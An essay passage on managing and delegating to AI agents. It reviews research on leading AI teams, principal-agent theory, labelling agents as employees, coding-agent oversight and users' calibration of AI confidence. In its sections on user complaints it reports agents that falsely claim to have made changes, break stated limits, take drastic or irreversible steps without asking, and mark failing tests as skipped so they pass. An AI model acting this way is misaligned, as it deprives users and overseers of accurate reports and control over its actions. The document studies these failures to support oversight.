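The teams worked on hidden-profile tasks, in which each member of a group holds different clues and nobody can find the answer alone. In one puzzle, the team had to identify a rare fish and the virus that had infected it, with five possible answers to each question. The leader and three followers each had eight clues, four shared by the whole team and four private. Some clues ruled out an answer, while others were distractions. The leader could exchange messages with every follower, but the followers could not write to each other. When time ran out, the leader divided 100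 percentage points among the possible answers to each question. Sometimes two or more answers were equally likely even with all the clues, so a perfect response might give 50% to each of two.

A leader whose team does well may just have had good followers. The researchers therefore randomly assigned each leader to six different human teams. Differences between followers partly average out over six teams, so if a leader's teams keep scoring well, she is probably the cause. The researchers estimated her total effect from her average score across the teams. For a second measure, they removed the part of this effect they could predict from "hard skills", such as how well she solved similar puzzles alone. The remainder is closer to what people usually mean by leadership.

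Each leader also led six teams of three GPT-4o agents through different puzzles of the same structure and difficulty. About half the leaders worked with people first and half with AI first.

Who led a team explained 50% of the variation in the human teams' scores and 57% in the AI teams'. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below. Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation was 0.81 for leaders' total effect and 0.69 after the researchers accounted for hard skills.

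The correction is necessary because six puzzles measure a leader only roughly. Chance moves her score up or down on each test, so the two scores agree less closely than the abilities behind them do. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people. The observed correlation for leaders' total effect was 0.67, so the correction implies reliabilities of about 0.83. Without hard skills, the observed correlation was 0.52 and the implied reliabilities are about 0.75.

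The corrected figure describes how closely the underlying abilities are related, but the observed one is more useful for choosing a leader. If scores follow a normal distribution, whichever of two leaders scores higher on the AI test would also score higher on the human test about 73% of the time. With perfectly reliable tests, that would rise to 80%. The AI test cost $23 per participant and the human test $114, so an employer might accept some mistakes to save money.

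### What good leaders did

Successful leaders of both human and AI teams asked more questions, had more back-and-forth conversations and wrote "we" and "us" more often. Writing more words did not clearly help. The best predictor of a leader's total effect was how well she solved similar puzzles alone. Other strong predictors were fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), skill at recognising emotions in AI-generated images of faces, and performance in a game about assigning workers to tasks, which rewards an understanding of comparative advantage. Gender, age, ethnicity and education did not predict success.

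Skill at recognising emotions is the most surprising of these, because everyone communicated by text and the AI agents had no faces. It correlated at 0.37 with success in leading AI agents and 0.45 with success in leading people. Controlling for fluid intelligence reduced the AI correlation to 0.24. Perhaps people who read faces well are also good at working out what someone else knows, or perhaps they just take more care over tests.

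Leaders who judged their own performance more accurately contributed somewhat more to their teams. The correlation was 0.21 when they led people and 0.16 when they led AI, though the second could be due to chance. Overconfident people were also more eager to lead, whether their followers were people or AI. A company that asks for volunteers to direct its AI agents may therefore get some of the people who are least aware of their own limits.

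The two settings also differed. A positive tone was associated with better results in human teams, but the link was weak and uncertain in AI teams. Some leaders said strong human followers were better to work with because they filtered out useless information and occasionally suggested how to approach the puzzle.

These results show that the two tests draw on many of the same abilities, but not that practice at one improves the other. Height helps in both basketball and volleyball, but playing basketball doesn't make anyone taller. To find out whether leading AI agents makes someone a better manager of people, researchers would have to train a random half of a group with AI agents and then test everyone with human teams.

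The similarity also comes partly from the design of the tests. Both used the same kind of puzzle, and the AI agents received much the same instructions as the human followers. Leaders collected information and made the decision themselves, so they never had to choose which tasks to hand over or judge finished work. An agent is likely to differ most from a colleague in those parts of the analyst's job.

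### Ability alone and ability with an AI

In everyday use, people usually work with one chatbot on problems they could also try alone. Riedl and Weidmann studied this situation using the 667-person dataset described at the start. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with an AI, and earned ten cents for each right answer.

To separate people's abilities from the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann used an item-response model, a method that test designers also use. For person i and question j, it has the form

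chance of a right answer alone = f(θᵢ − βⱼ)

chance of a right answer with AI = f(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ)

where f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. θ is the person's ability alone and κ is her ability with AI. β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when they have an AI.

Suppose a question has β = 1 and γ = 0. Someone with θ = 0 and κ = 1.6 has a 27% chance of answering correctly alone and a 65% chance with AI. Someone with θ = 1 and κ = 1.4 has a 50% chance alone but only a 60% chance with AI. The first person is better at working with the AI, even though the second is better at the subject. A model with only one ability per person could not represent this difference, and it predicted people's answers clearly worse.

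People's chance of answering correctly rose by an average of 24 percentage points when they worked with GPT-4o and 16 when they worked with Llama-3.1-8B. Riedl and Weidmann put the gains at 29 and 23 points in an earlier version of the analysis. Llama answered only 39% of the questions correctly by itself, compared with 55.5% for people alone, so people can't have gained just by copying its answers. Skill at answering questions alone still helped people who had an AI, but only about half as much as it helped people who didn't.

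Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know, is the main link to management. Previous research on human teams, some of it by Riedl and Weidmann, found that people who are good at this contribute more to a team but do no better alone. The ratings of prompts described earlier show a similar pattern with AI. The same person also got better replies when their prompt took more account than usual of the information the model had. Differences in experience between people can't explain this, because it compares each person's prompts with one another.

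The contrast between working alone and working with AI was weak in the main analysis but became clearer with a narrower definition of theory of mind. The measurement is harder to trust because language models rated both the prompts and the replies, and when people rated a sample of the conversations, individual raters hardly agreed with each other. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they cannot show that theory of mind causes the better results, but their findings fit those of Weidmann and colleagues. Together, the findings make it likely that working well with people and with AI depends partly on a shared social ability.

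### What a manager can take for granted

That ability helps the analyst explain her task, but it doesn't let her predict how an agent will behave once it starts. Her experience with people may mislead her about that behavior.

A good colleague's abilities are more consistent across tasks than an AI's. Someone who can explain a statute can almost certainly copy a date from it correctly, and a manager who knows this doesn't check the dates. People seem to expect an AI to have even fewer weak spots than a person, which goes beyond projecting human abilities onto it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that participants expected AI agents to perform better than other people on average and to vary less between types of problem.

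Managers also leave a lot unsaid. A colleague asked to collect wage figures knows without being told not to spend the department's annual budget on a database. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an AI agent doesn't know an organisation's standards of conduct unless somebody provides them, may struggle to balance them against its other instructions, and can read a task in ways that no employee would. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give the example of a user who asks for the best possible app without mentioning money. They also describe a student who accidentally used up a whole course's AI allowance. The analyst therefore has to write down limits that a colleague would find too obvious to need stating.

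Her knowledge of an agent can also go out of date overnight. A manager may take months to learn what a new employee does well, but can then use that knowledge for years. Schneier and Sanders advise managers to assume that an AI's abilities and behaviour will change much faster than a person's. This limits how much effort is worth putting into learning one version. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's figures, knowing which tasks suited the agent saved up to about 22 minutes per task. If the analyst spends ten hours testing a model to learn this, she needs at least 27 tasks to recover the time. At five tasks a week, that takes more than five weeks, and the developer may have released a successor by then. Some of what she learned will probably still apply, but she has to test which parts.

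Giving five employees the same assignment and discarding four of the results would waste money and annoy the staff, but doing this with agents can be sensible because copies are cheap. Schneier and Sanders describe a Microsoft system in which up to five teams of AI agents raced to finish the same task. Five teams finished about twice as fast as one, with no loss of effectiveness, for about twice the computing cost. Management training offers little guidance on when to duplicate work like this because it assumes that workers are scarce. Copies also tend to share weaknesses, so agreement among five agents is weaker evidence than agreement among five colleagues who worked separately.

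### No career at stake

Economists analyse delegation with principal-agent theory. A principal, such as an employer, gives work to an agent, which here means anyone who acts on the principal's behalf. The theory assumes the agent has his own interests and dislikes effort. The principal sees the result, but not how hard the agent worked or everything he knows. Ordering him to be careful isn't enough, so she makes his reward depend on the result.

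Suppose the analyst's colleague gets a legal summary right 90% of the time if he checks every article and 60% of the time if he doesn't. He would want €60 for the trouble of checking. If the company pays him a bonus of B for a correct summary, he will check when

0.9B − 60 > 0.6B

which means that B must be more than €200. In general, the bonus has to exceed the cost of the effort divided by the increase in the chance of success. In practice, a career does much of this work without an explicit bonus. The colleague checks because a bad mistake could cost him a promotion, and when he is unsure of the law he admits it for the same reason.

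Part of principal-agent theory carries over to AI. An analyst can't easily tell whether an AI agent consulted the current statute or relied on its training data. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, identifies three old problems that remain: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, it has discretion over how to act, and it may not act in the principal's interest. Kolt argues that the standard remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

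The comparison with managing people fails most clearly on incentives. The calculation above needs a cost of effort and a reward that the worker wants, and an AI agent has no obvious equivalent of either. Schneier and Sanders recall that early users of ChatGPT seemed to get better answers by offering it a tip or threatening it. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested this on difficult academic questions and found no meaningful overall effect. Changing the wording sometimes made a big difference to a single question, but they found no reliable way to predict which one. They didn't test long pieces of work, but their result gives a manager no reason to think that promises will make an agent more careful.

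Training can partly take the place of pay. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that developers can program or train what an AI agent optimises, which gives them more control than an employer has over an employee's wishes. But the analyst has much less control, because a company with its own interests trains the agent. For example, a provider that charges by use earns more when an agent takes a long route to the answer. In this respect she is more like a temp agency's client than an employer.

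Monitoring an agent is easier than monitoring a person in some ways and harder in others. The analyst can give an agent the same task ten times, keep a full record of what it did, or plant errors in a document to see whether it finds them, which few colleagues would tolerate. But an agent can produce more work in an hour than she can read in a day. It also has no reputation to lose by bluffing, so its confident tone is weaker evidence that it is right than a colleague's would be. She therefore has good reason to check an agent's summary even when she would accept the same one from a colleague.

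### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies have taken the analogy literally and given AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart.

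The researchers then ran an experiment, with 813 of these managers in the final analysis. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, either budgets or job descriptions, that contained deliberate errors. The documents were identical across three groups, but a third of the managers read that an AI tool had produced them, another third that they were by ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that they were by Alex, a human employee.

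Across all managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It did have effects among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on a chart.

| Managers at companies with AI agents on a chart | "AI tool" | Estimated change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | +22 points |
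| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of her corrections that were right, fell by 16%. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026) reports the result as 18% fewer errors found, which is a slightly different measure.

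Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers check a tool's output as if it were their own work but see an employee's draft as someone else's responsibility. Interviewed by Dunham (2026) for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compared this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then blaming Steve for the mistakes. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that people at one company in the research would ask why an agent called Kevin had made a mistake. A manager who shifts responsibility to a human employee can at least expect the employee to feel the consequences, such as a lost bonus or a warning, but an AI faces none and so cannot bear the responsibility.

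Managers seem to have supervised ALEX-3 less carefully than they would supervise either a person or a tool. Among those with AI agents on their charts, the label "human employee" produced no similar fall in accuracy and no rise in requests for review, so the problem isn't that they treated the AI like a person.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. If the experiment had the same share of managers with AI agents on their charts as the survey, it had only about 60 of them for each label. The shift in responsibility was marginally significant. Companies that put AI agents on their charts tend to be larger and are more often in technology, although Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, industry or managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern.

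The rise in requests for another review may even have been a good thing. The experiment paid managers for asking when they had found fewer than half the errors, and fined them for asking when they had found most. Managers in this group found only 37% on average when the drafts came from a "tool", so asking was usually the right decision. With the "AI employee" label, they found fewer errors but more of them asked for another review, so their requests matched their actual performance better.

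*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with an AI can lead others to hold that employee mainly responsible when a decision causes harm. A manager could therefore feel less responsible for an agent's work while others hold her more responsible for it. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. That would settle who takes the blame, but the experiment did not test whether it would make the owner check the agent's work more carefully.

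## What is left to do once a task is handed over?

Someone responsible for an agent's mistakes has to prevent or find them, and much of that work comes before the agent starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits and wrote standing instructions in advance, planned the work with the agent, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed its output.

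Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests which decisions people keep. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In a typical session they wrote about four prompts, each of which set off around ten actions.

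### Saying what counts as done

Any request leaves something out, and the agent has to fill the gap. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions for developers' objections to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings, the request had left out something important. For example, an agent might take "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages. Both readings are sensible, so the developer may not notice the ambiguity until she sees the wrong version.

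The analyst can close some gaps by describing the finished product instead of the topic. For the legal section, she could ask how long it would take and how much it would cost to dismiss ten people in Warsaw. She could also ask for the relevant article of law beside each statement so that she can check it faster.

The person handing over a task can't specify everything. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they often didn't know in advance how much detail an agent needed, and that at some point explaining a task takes longer than doing it. Many therefore asked for a plan and corrected it before the agent began, or split the work into small parts that they could test separately. A misunderstanding is much easier to fix in a plan than in a finished report. But some developers then mistook the approved plan for a record of what the agent had done.

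### Limits, and when to look in

Agents don't always follow explicit instructions either. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, the most common complaint (38%) was that the agent had broken a constraint the developer had stated. One developer wanted a minimal change to a database column and got a full migration. Complaints became rarer over time, but broken constraints made up a growing share of them.

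If a limit is important, it is safer to make the forbidden action impossible. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, including scheduling and payroll. The agents could change code and use test data, but file permissions and the system's design kept them from accessing the practice's real data. New features went live only after she tried them in a private copy and approved them.

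She kept control of the points where an agent's work became permanent, rather than reading the code line by line. That is also a reasonable way to decide when to check on an agent. The analyst could review the plan, check again before the agent sends an email or spends money, and otherwise leave it alone.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents work. Most gave them small tasks that finished quickly. Some found that an agent seldom recovered after going wrong, so they stopped it and started again with a better prompt. But an agent that works for hours can waste far more time or money between checks, and a limit on either is an easy precaution. The next section covers how people's habits of approving and interrupting change with use.

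### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied users' accounts of what they call delegation failures, in which an agent acting for a user carries out a task in a way the user did not expect. Failures on tasks that were simply too hard for the agent don't count. The researchers used a language model to search 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers' taxonomy divides these failures into 23 types in seven groups.

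| Group | Share of reported failures | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports a change it never made |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Takes a drastic step without asking |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounds surer than the evidence allows |
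| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals one customer's details to another |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Passes a test without doing the work |

These shares describe what people post about, mostly in programming communities, and are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read about five types of failure and said which they had experienced. How often a type appeared on Reddit had no relation to how many of these users had experienced it. Excessive flattery and apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

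An agent can finish a task and still break an expectation the user never stated. In one scenario from the survey, based on real posts, a user asks an agent for small changes to a program. The agent makes them and immediately uploads them to the shared copy of the project. The user had expected to see the changes first but hadn't said so. The code may be fine, and the work would pass a test that checked only the code.

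In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks, including drafting and sending an email to ask a professor for clarification. Students regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated its output as successful, a reaction the paper calls "delegation regret". Their trust fell to 3.10 out of 5 for the email, and their wish for the agent to ask first reached 4.65, the highest for any task. Checking which file to submit for a grade had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction, perhaps because students could verify the agent's choice.

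The students' task did include sending the email, so the agent arguably stayed within its instructions. A human assistant would probably have offered to show them the draft first, and the students may not have realised that they needed to ask. With only one such task, the experiment can't separate the effect of the email being irreversible from the effect of a professor seeing it. The analyst can't list all her expectations, but she can require a preview of anything that other people will see or that she can't reverse, which covers many cases she hasn't thought of.

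**False reports.** In another of the survey's scenarios, an agent says it has created a document and updated three others, but the new document is empty and the other three haven't changed. Such inaccurate reports appeared in 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, and their share was also growing. The user needs no expertise to discover this kind of failure, but she has to open the files instead of just reading the agent's account.

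An agent can meet the terms of a request without doing the work. One Reddit user asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Similarly, an agent could satisfy the analyst's request for article numbers by citing real articles about something else. Few people reported failures like this, but some may have gone unnoticed.

Survey participants thought the more serious types of failure were harder to notice. But only about half of the ratings came from people who had experienced the failure in question. Those people found failures less serious and easier to notice than people who were imagining them did, so some of the pattern may reflect fear of the unfamiliar.

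Most failures in the coding sessions wasted developers' time and reduced their trust but did no lasting damage. Tang and colleagues report that only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and that 91% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. The 91% figure isn't strong evidence that agents can't fix their own mistakes, because the researchers counted a problem only if the developer had objected to it. Their data therefore leave out mistakes that agents found and corrected by themselves.

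### Checking the checks

People often can't read everything an agent produces, so they rely on shortcuts. The developers in the interviews skimmed the agent's summaries and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they are reliable only when the summaries are accurate and the tests are thorough.

The operator of the healthcare platform learned this from a series of failures. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 17 of 20 checks pass and three never run, such a report shows 100%, although only 85% of the checks passed. Worst of all, a monitor classified slow but legitimate work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted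 the service.

She told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check that a test worked, she had the failure it was meant to catch recreated, then confirmed that the test failed. The needless repairs are a reason to let a checker raise an alarm but not act on it, at least until it has a record of being right.

Ferris and Bonilla later compared the platform's checks with public security standards and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is impressive for someone without training, but it doesn't establish that the platform was secure, and we can't tell from a single case whether her methods reduced the number of defects.

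### Who succeeds with a coding agent?

Most of this work requires some knowledge of what a good result looks like. Anthropic tried to measure the value of this knowledge by having Claude rate each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. It covered only expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used that language could count as an expert if she stated exactly which rules a script must enforce and caught the case it got wrong.

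A model also assessed whether each session succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. The figures below compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and adjust for whether the user worked in software.

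| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. When a session ran into trouble, novices failed without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

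Anthropic's expertise rating partly measures how well people delegate, which complicates its conclusion that knowing the subject makes people more effective with an agent. Suppose two accountants know payroll equally well. One asks Claude for a script and tells it to test the script against last month's payroll, while the other just asks for the script. The first will probably get a higher expertise rating, and if the test passes, she will also have the hard evidence needed for verified success. Expertise would then appear to lead to success, although neither accountant knows more than the other.

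Partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence, also rose with expertise, so how success was verified can't explain the whole pattern. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user who writes clearly may be rated higher on both. Riedl and Weidmann's ratings of prompts had a similar weakness. To separate knowledge of the subject from skill at delegating, researchers would have to test users' knowledge before the session.

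Either reading supports the idea that precise directions and well-chosen checks go with better results, but the two readings lead to different advice. If the better results come from knowing the subject, a novice should study it, but if they come from the directions and checks themselves, she might improve just by practising those.

Claude also did more per prompt for experts, taking about 12 actions compared with five for novices. Much of this gap reflects differences in their tasks and the models they used. After adjusting for such differences, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale increased the number of actions by 9%, or about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% before adjustment.

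A user's occupation made less difference than their rated expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software group, and managers had the highest rate, slightly above software engineers.

These figures only weakly support Mollick's view that management experience helps. Anthropic points out that managers may just be more likely to say when they are satisfied, which the study counted as evidence of success. The study also used the official US classification of occupations, which counts people who manage software teams as managers, so some of the managers may be engineers by training. And a model guessed each person's occupation from clues in the transcript, which it could do in only about 70% of sessions.

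### Checking what one could not have done

People often turn to AI for help in fields they don't know, where they are least able to check its answers. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, followed 15 researchers who used ChatGPT for one to two weeks on projects that spanned two fields. Twelve were highly confident in their main field, but only four in their second. They relied on ChatGPT for knowledge of the second field, where they were less able to verify its answers, and examined its output more critically in their main field.

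Checking a task can even be harder than doing it. If the analyst summarised Polish employment law herself, she would read the statute, notice the passages she didn't understand and know which chapters she had skipped. When she checks a finished summary, she sees only what the agent included. The most serious error may be an exception that the summary leaves out, and she will miss it if she doesn't know it exists. Because the agent's text is fluent, she also loses the warnings that her own slow progress would have given her.

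In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, every participant felt able to solve the simple problems, but only 86% felt able to verify a solution. For complex problems, 64% felt able to solve them and 59% felt able to verify a solution, a difference too small to mean much in such a sample. Participants were also rating their own ability, and the picture-labelling experiments showed that such ratings can be badly wrong.

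*AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes an AI that was reproducing a published genomics analysis. It ran the analysis on reduced datasets, which made the results statistically meaningless, and chose unsuitable statistical tests. A biologist corrected the errors, several of which would probably have passed as valid results without someone who knew the field. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

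Experts in a field can also miss an AI's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some errors the researchers had planted. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At these rates, if ten ratings in a hundred were wrong, experts would catch about four of the errors, miss the other six, and object to nine correct ratings.

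*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that overseeing AI takes little competence where an easy check exists and full competence everywhere else. It adds that the tasks for which AI is most useful, including research-level argument, have no such check. That is too pessimistic about mathematics. Anthropic notes that Claude has written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone who can't follow the proof can still rely on it if she trusts the checker and knows that the formal statement is Fermat's theorem, but nothing comparable exists for employment law.

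Being able to do a task is therefore a poor test of whether someone can responsibly delegate it. It matters more whether she could tell if the work had gone wrong, and what would happen if she couldn't. The analyst can delegate a web page she doesn't know how to build, because she can click through it. She can even delegate a backup system if she has the agent restore last week's backup to an empty machine and then looks for records she remembers.

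She has no such check for the legal summary. She can use the article numbers to check the summary's claims against the law, but not to confirm that the summary is complete. That may be enough if the company only wants to know whether Warsaw deserves a closer look. A Polish lawyer should read the summary before the company hires anyone there. A second agent is a weaker safeguard because it may miss the same exception.

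### Recording what happened

What a check reveals about the agent is useful only if it affects the next task. The healthcare operator kept a rulebook that her main coding agent reread at the start of every session. When she confirmed a failure, she had the agent fix it, search for similar problems elsewhere and propose a lesson, which entered the rulebook if she approved it. Without a process like this, people may have to keep making the same corrections. Tang and colleagues found that problems tended to persist across sessions in the same project.

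People also need a record for themselves, because they remember failures poorly. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific delegation failure. Together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types of failure, and nobody mentioned flattery. After the participants read the scenarios, every type was familiar to at least one of them from experience.

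The analyst should note what the task was, how she discovered the problem, and whether her instructions or the agent's work caused it. The most common remedy in the survey was to change the instructions, which helps if they were unclear but may do little if the agent ignored them. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, discarded all its changes and made the correction by hand. The participant then began stating the limits of each task explicitly and always read the list of changes before saving them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

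## Does experience make people better at it?

Whether people get better at delegating to AI with experience depends largely on the feedback they get. In laboratory experiments, people who are told immediately whether an AI was right can learn within minutes how much to trust it. People at work rarely get such clear feedback, and the evidence that they improve with practice is much weaker.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

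*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether 200 people could learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. They found out immediately and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

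The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four versions of the AI, all of which were right half the time. The standard version was usually right when its confidence was above 50% and usually wrong when it was below. The threshold was about 75% for an overconfident version and about 25% for an underconfident one. In the reversed version, low confidence meant the answer was probably right. Someone who knew their version's pattern could have judged 97% of its answers correctly.

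| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI became more suspicious of it and also better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. At first they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

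Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two parts. The first describes how a person turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into her own estimate, v, of its chance of being right:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts the AI's confidence as it is. If w is negative, they trust the AI less when it is more confident.

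The second part describes how she learns. Let g be 1 if the AI turned out to be right and 0 if it was wrong. After each trial,

b increases by α × (g − v)

w increases by α′ × (g − v) × log(c/(1 − c))

where α and α′ are learning rates, which can differ between right and wrong answers. The bigger the surprise, the more she changes her mind.

On average, participants started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. Suppose one of them sees the overconfident AI give a wrong answer with 90% confidence. At the average learning rates for that group, her estimate of the chance that an answer with 90% confidence is right falls from 89% to 82%. Her estimate for answers with 50% confidence also falls, from 65% to 55%, because most of the change is in b, her general trust. By the fiftieth trial, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. She would now give an answer with 60% confidence about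 a 32% chance of being right, down from 71% at the start. The true chance is about 1%, based on how the researchers generated the scores, so her estimate is still too high, but she will usually make the right decision.

The model predicted 75% of people's individual decisions. Its estimates of people's beliefs are indirect, because the researchers inferred them from how often people accepted answers, and acceptance can differ from belief. Someone who thinks every answer has a 70% chance of being correct should accept them all, and a careless participant may reject answers that she believes.

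With the reversed AI, 44% of participants had failed to learn the pattern by the end, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers describe these people as resistant to changing their beliefs. But their average w had fallen to almost zero, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign, though they hadn't adopted the opposite rule. The successful learners ended with a w of about −2.15.

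Biswas and colleagues found that over ten rounds, people revised their estimates of an AI only about half as far as they should have. Li and Steyvers' participants had fifty rounds, and most came fairly close to the right rule, which suggests that people can correct their estimates further if they keep seeing results.

However, the conditions for learning were unusually good. Participants received feedback on every judgement, the pattern was simple, and the AI never changed. They also had no opinions of their own about the dots that could interfere. The session lasted about nine minutes, and nobody tested whether the learning lasted until the next day.

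### Learning without a clock

People can also use an AI repeatedly without finding out what they need to know. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people in total on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. The AI was a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

In one experiment, some people predicted how long such tasks would take with and without AI. Others did the tasks, either with or without AI, while a hidden timer ran.

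| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured saving is small enough to be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people with AI took longer than people without it, at 70.2 seconds compared with 60.2. People predicted their unaided time well but misjudged their time with AI. They underestimated C, the term in the delegation rule for the time it takes to instruct the AI and check its work. On average, they spent 48.7 seconds writing prompts and another 37.6 waiting for and dealing with the replies. They expected a much smaller saving, about 11 seconds, from the help of a highly intelligent fellow participant.

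The comparison somewhat disadvantages the AI. People in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, even for sums they would normally do in their heads. The researchers also excluded poor and incorrect answers, which made up 4.7% of those written without AI and 2.3% of those written with it, so the AI may have improved answers in a way the times don't measure. But in another experiment, where people could choose whether to use AI, they used it for 38% of the easy tasks and it still saved them no time. A separate group had predicted they would use it for 20%.

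The third experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. The researchers had some of the 592 participants do two tasks with AI and others do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Working alone first did not reduce AI use below that of a group who had done no earlier tasks, so the difference came from using the AI. Working alone was faster on these tasks, but people who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree afterwards that it was.

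Some participants may simply have carried on as they began, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They also answered the question about speed after making their choices, so those who had chosen AI again may have been justifying that choice. The study took place within one session, so it doesn't show whether the habit would last even a week.

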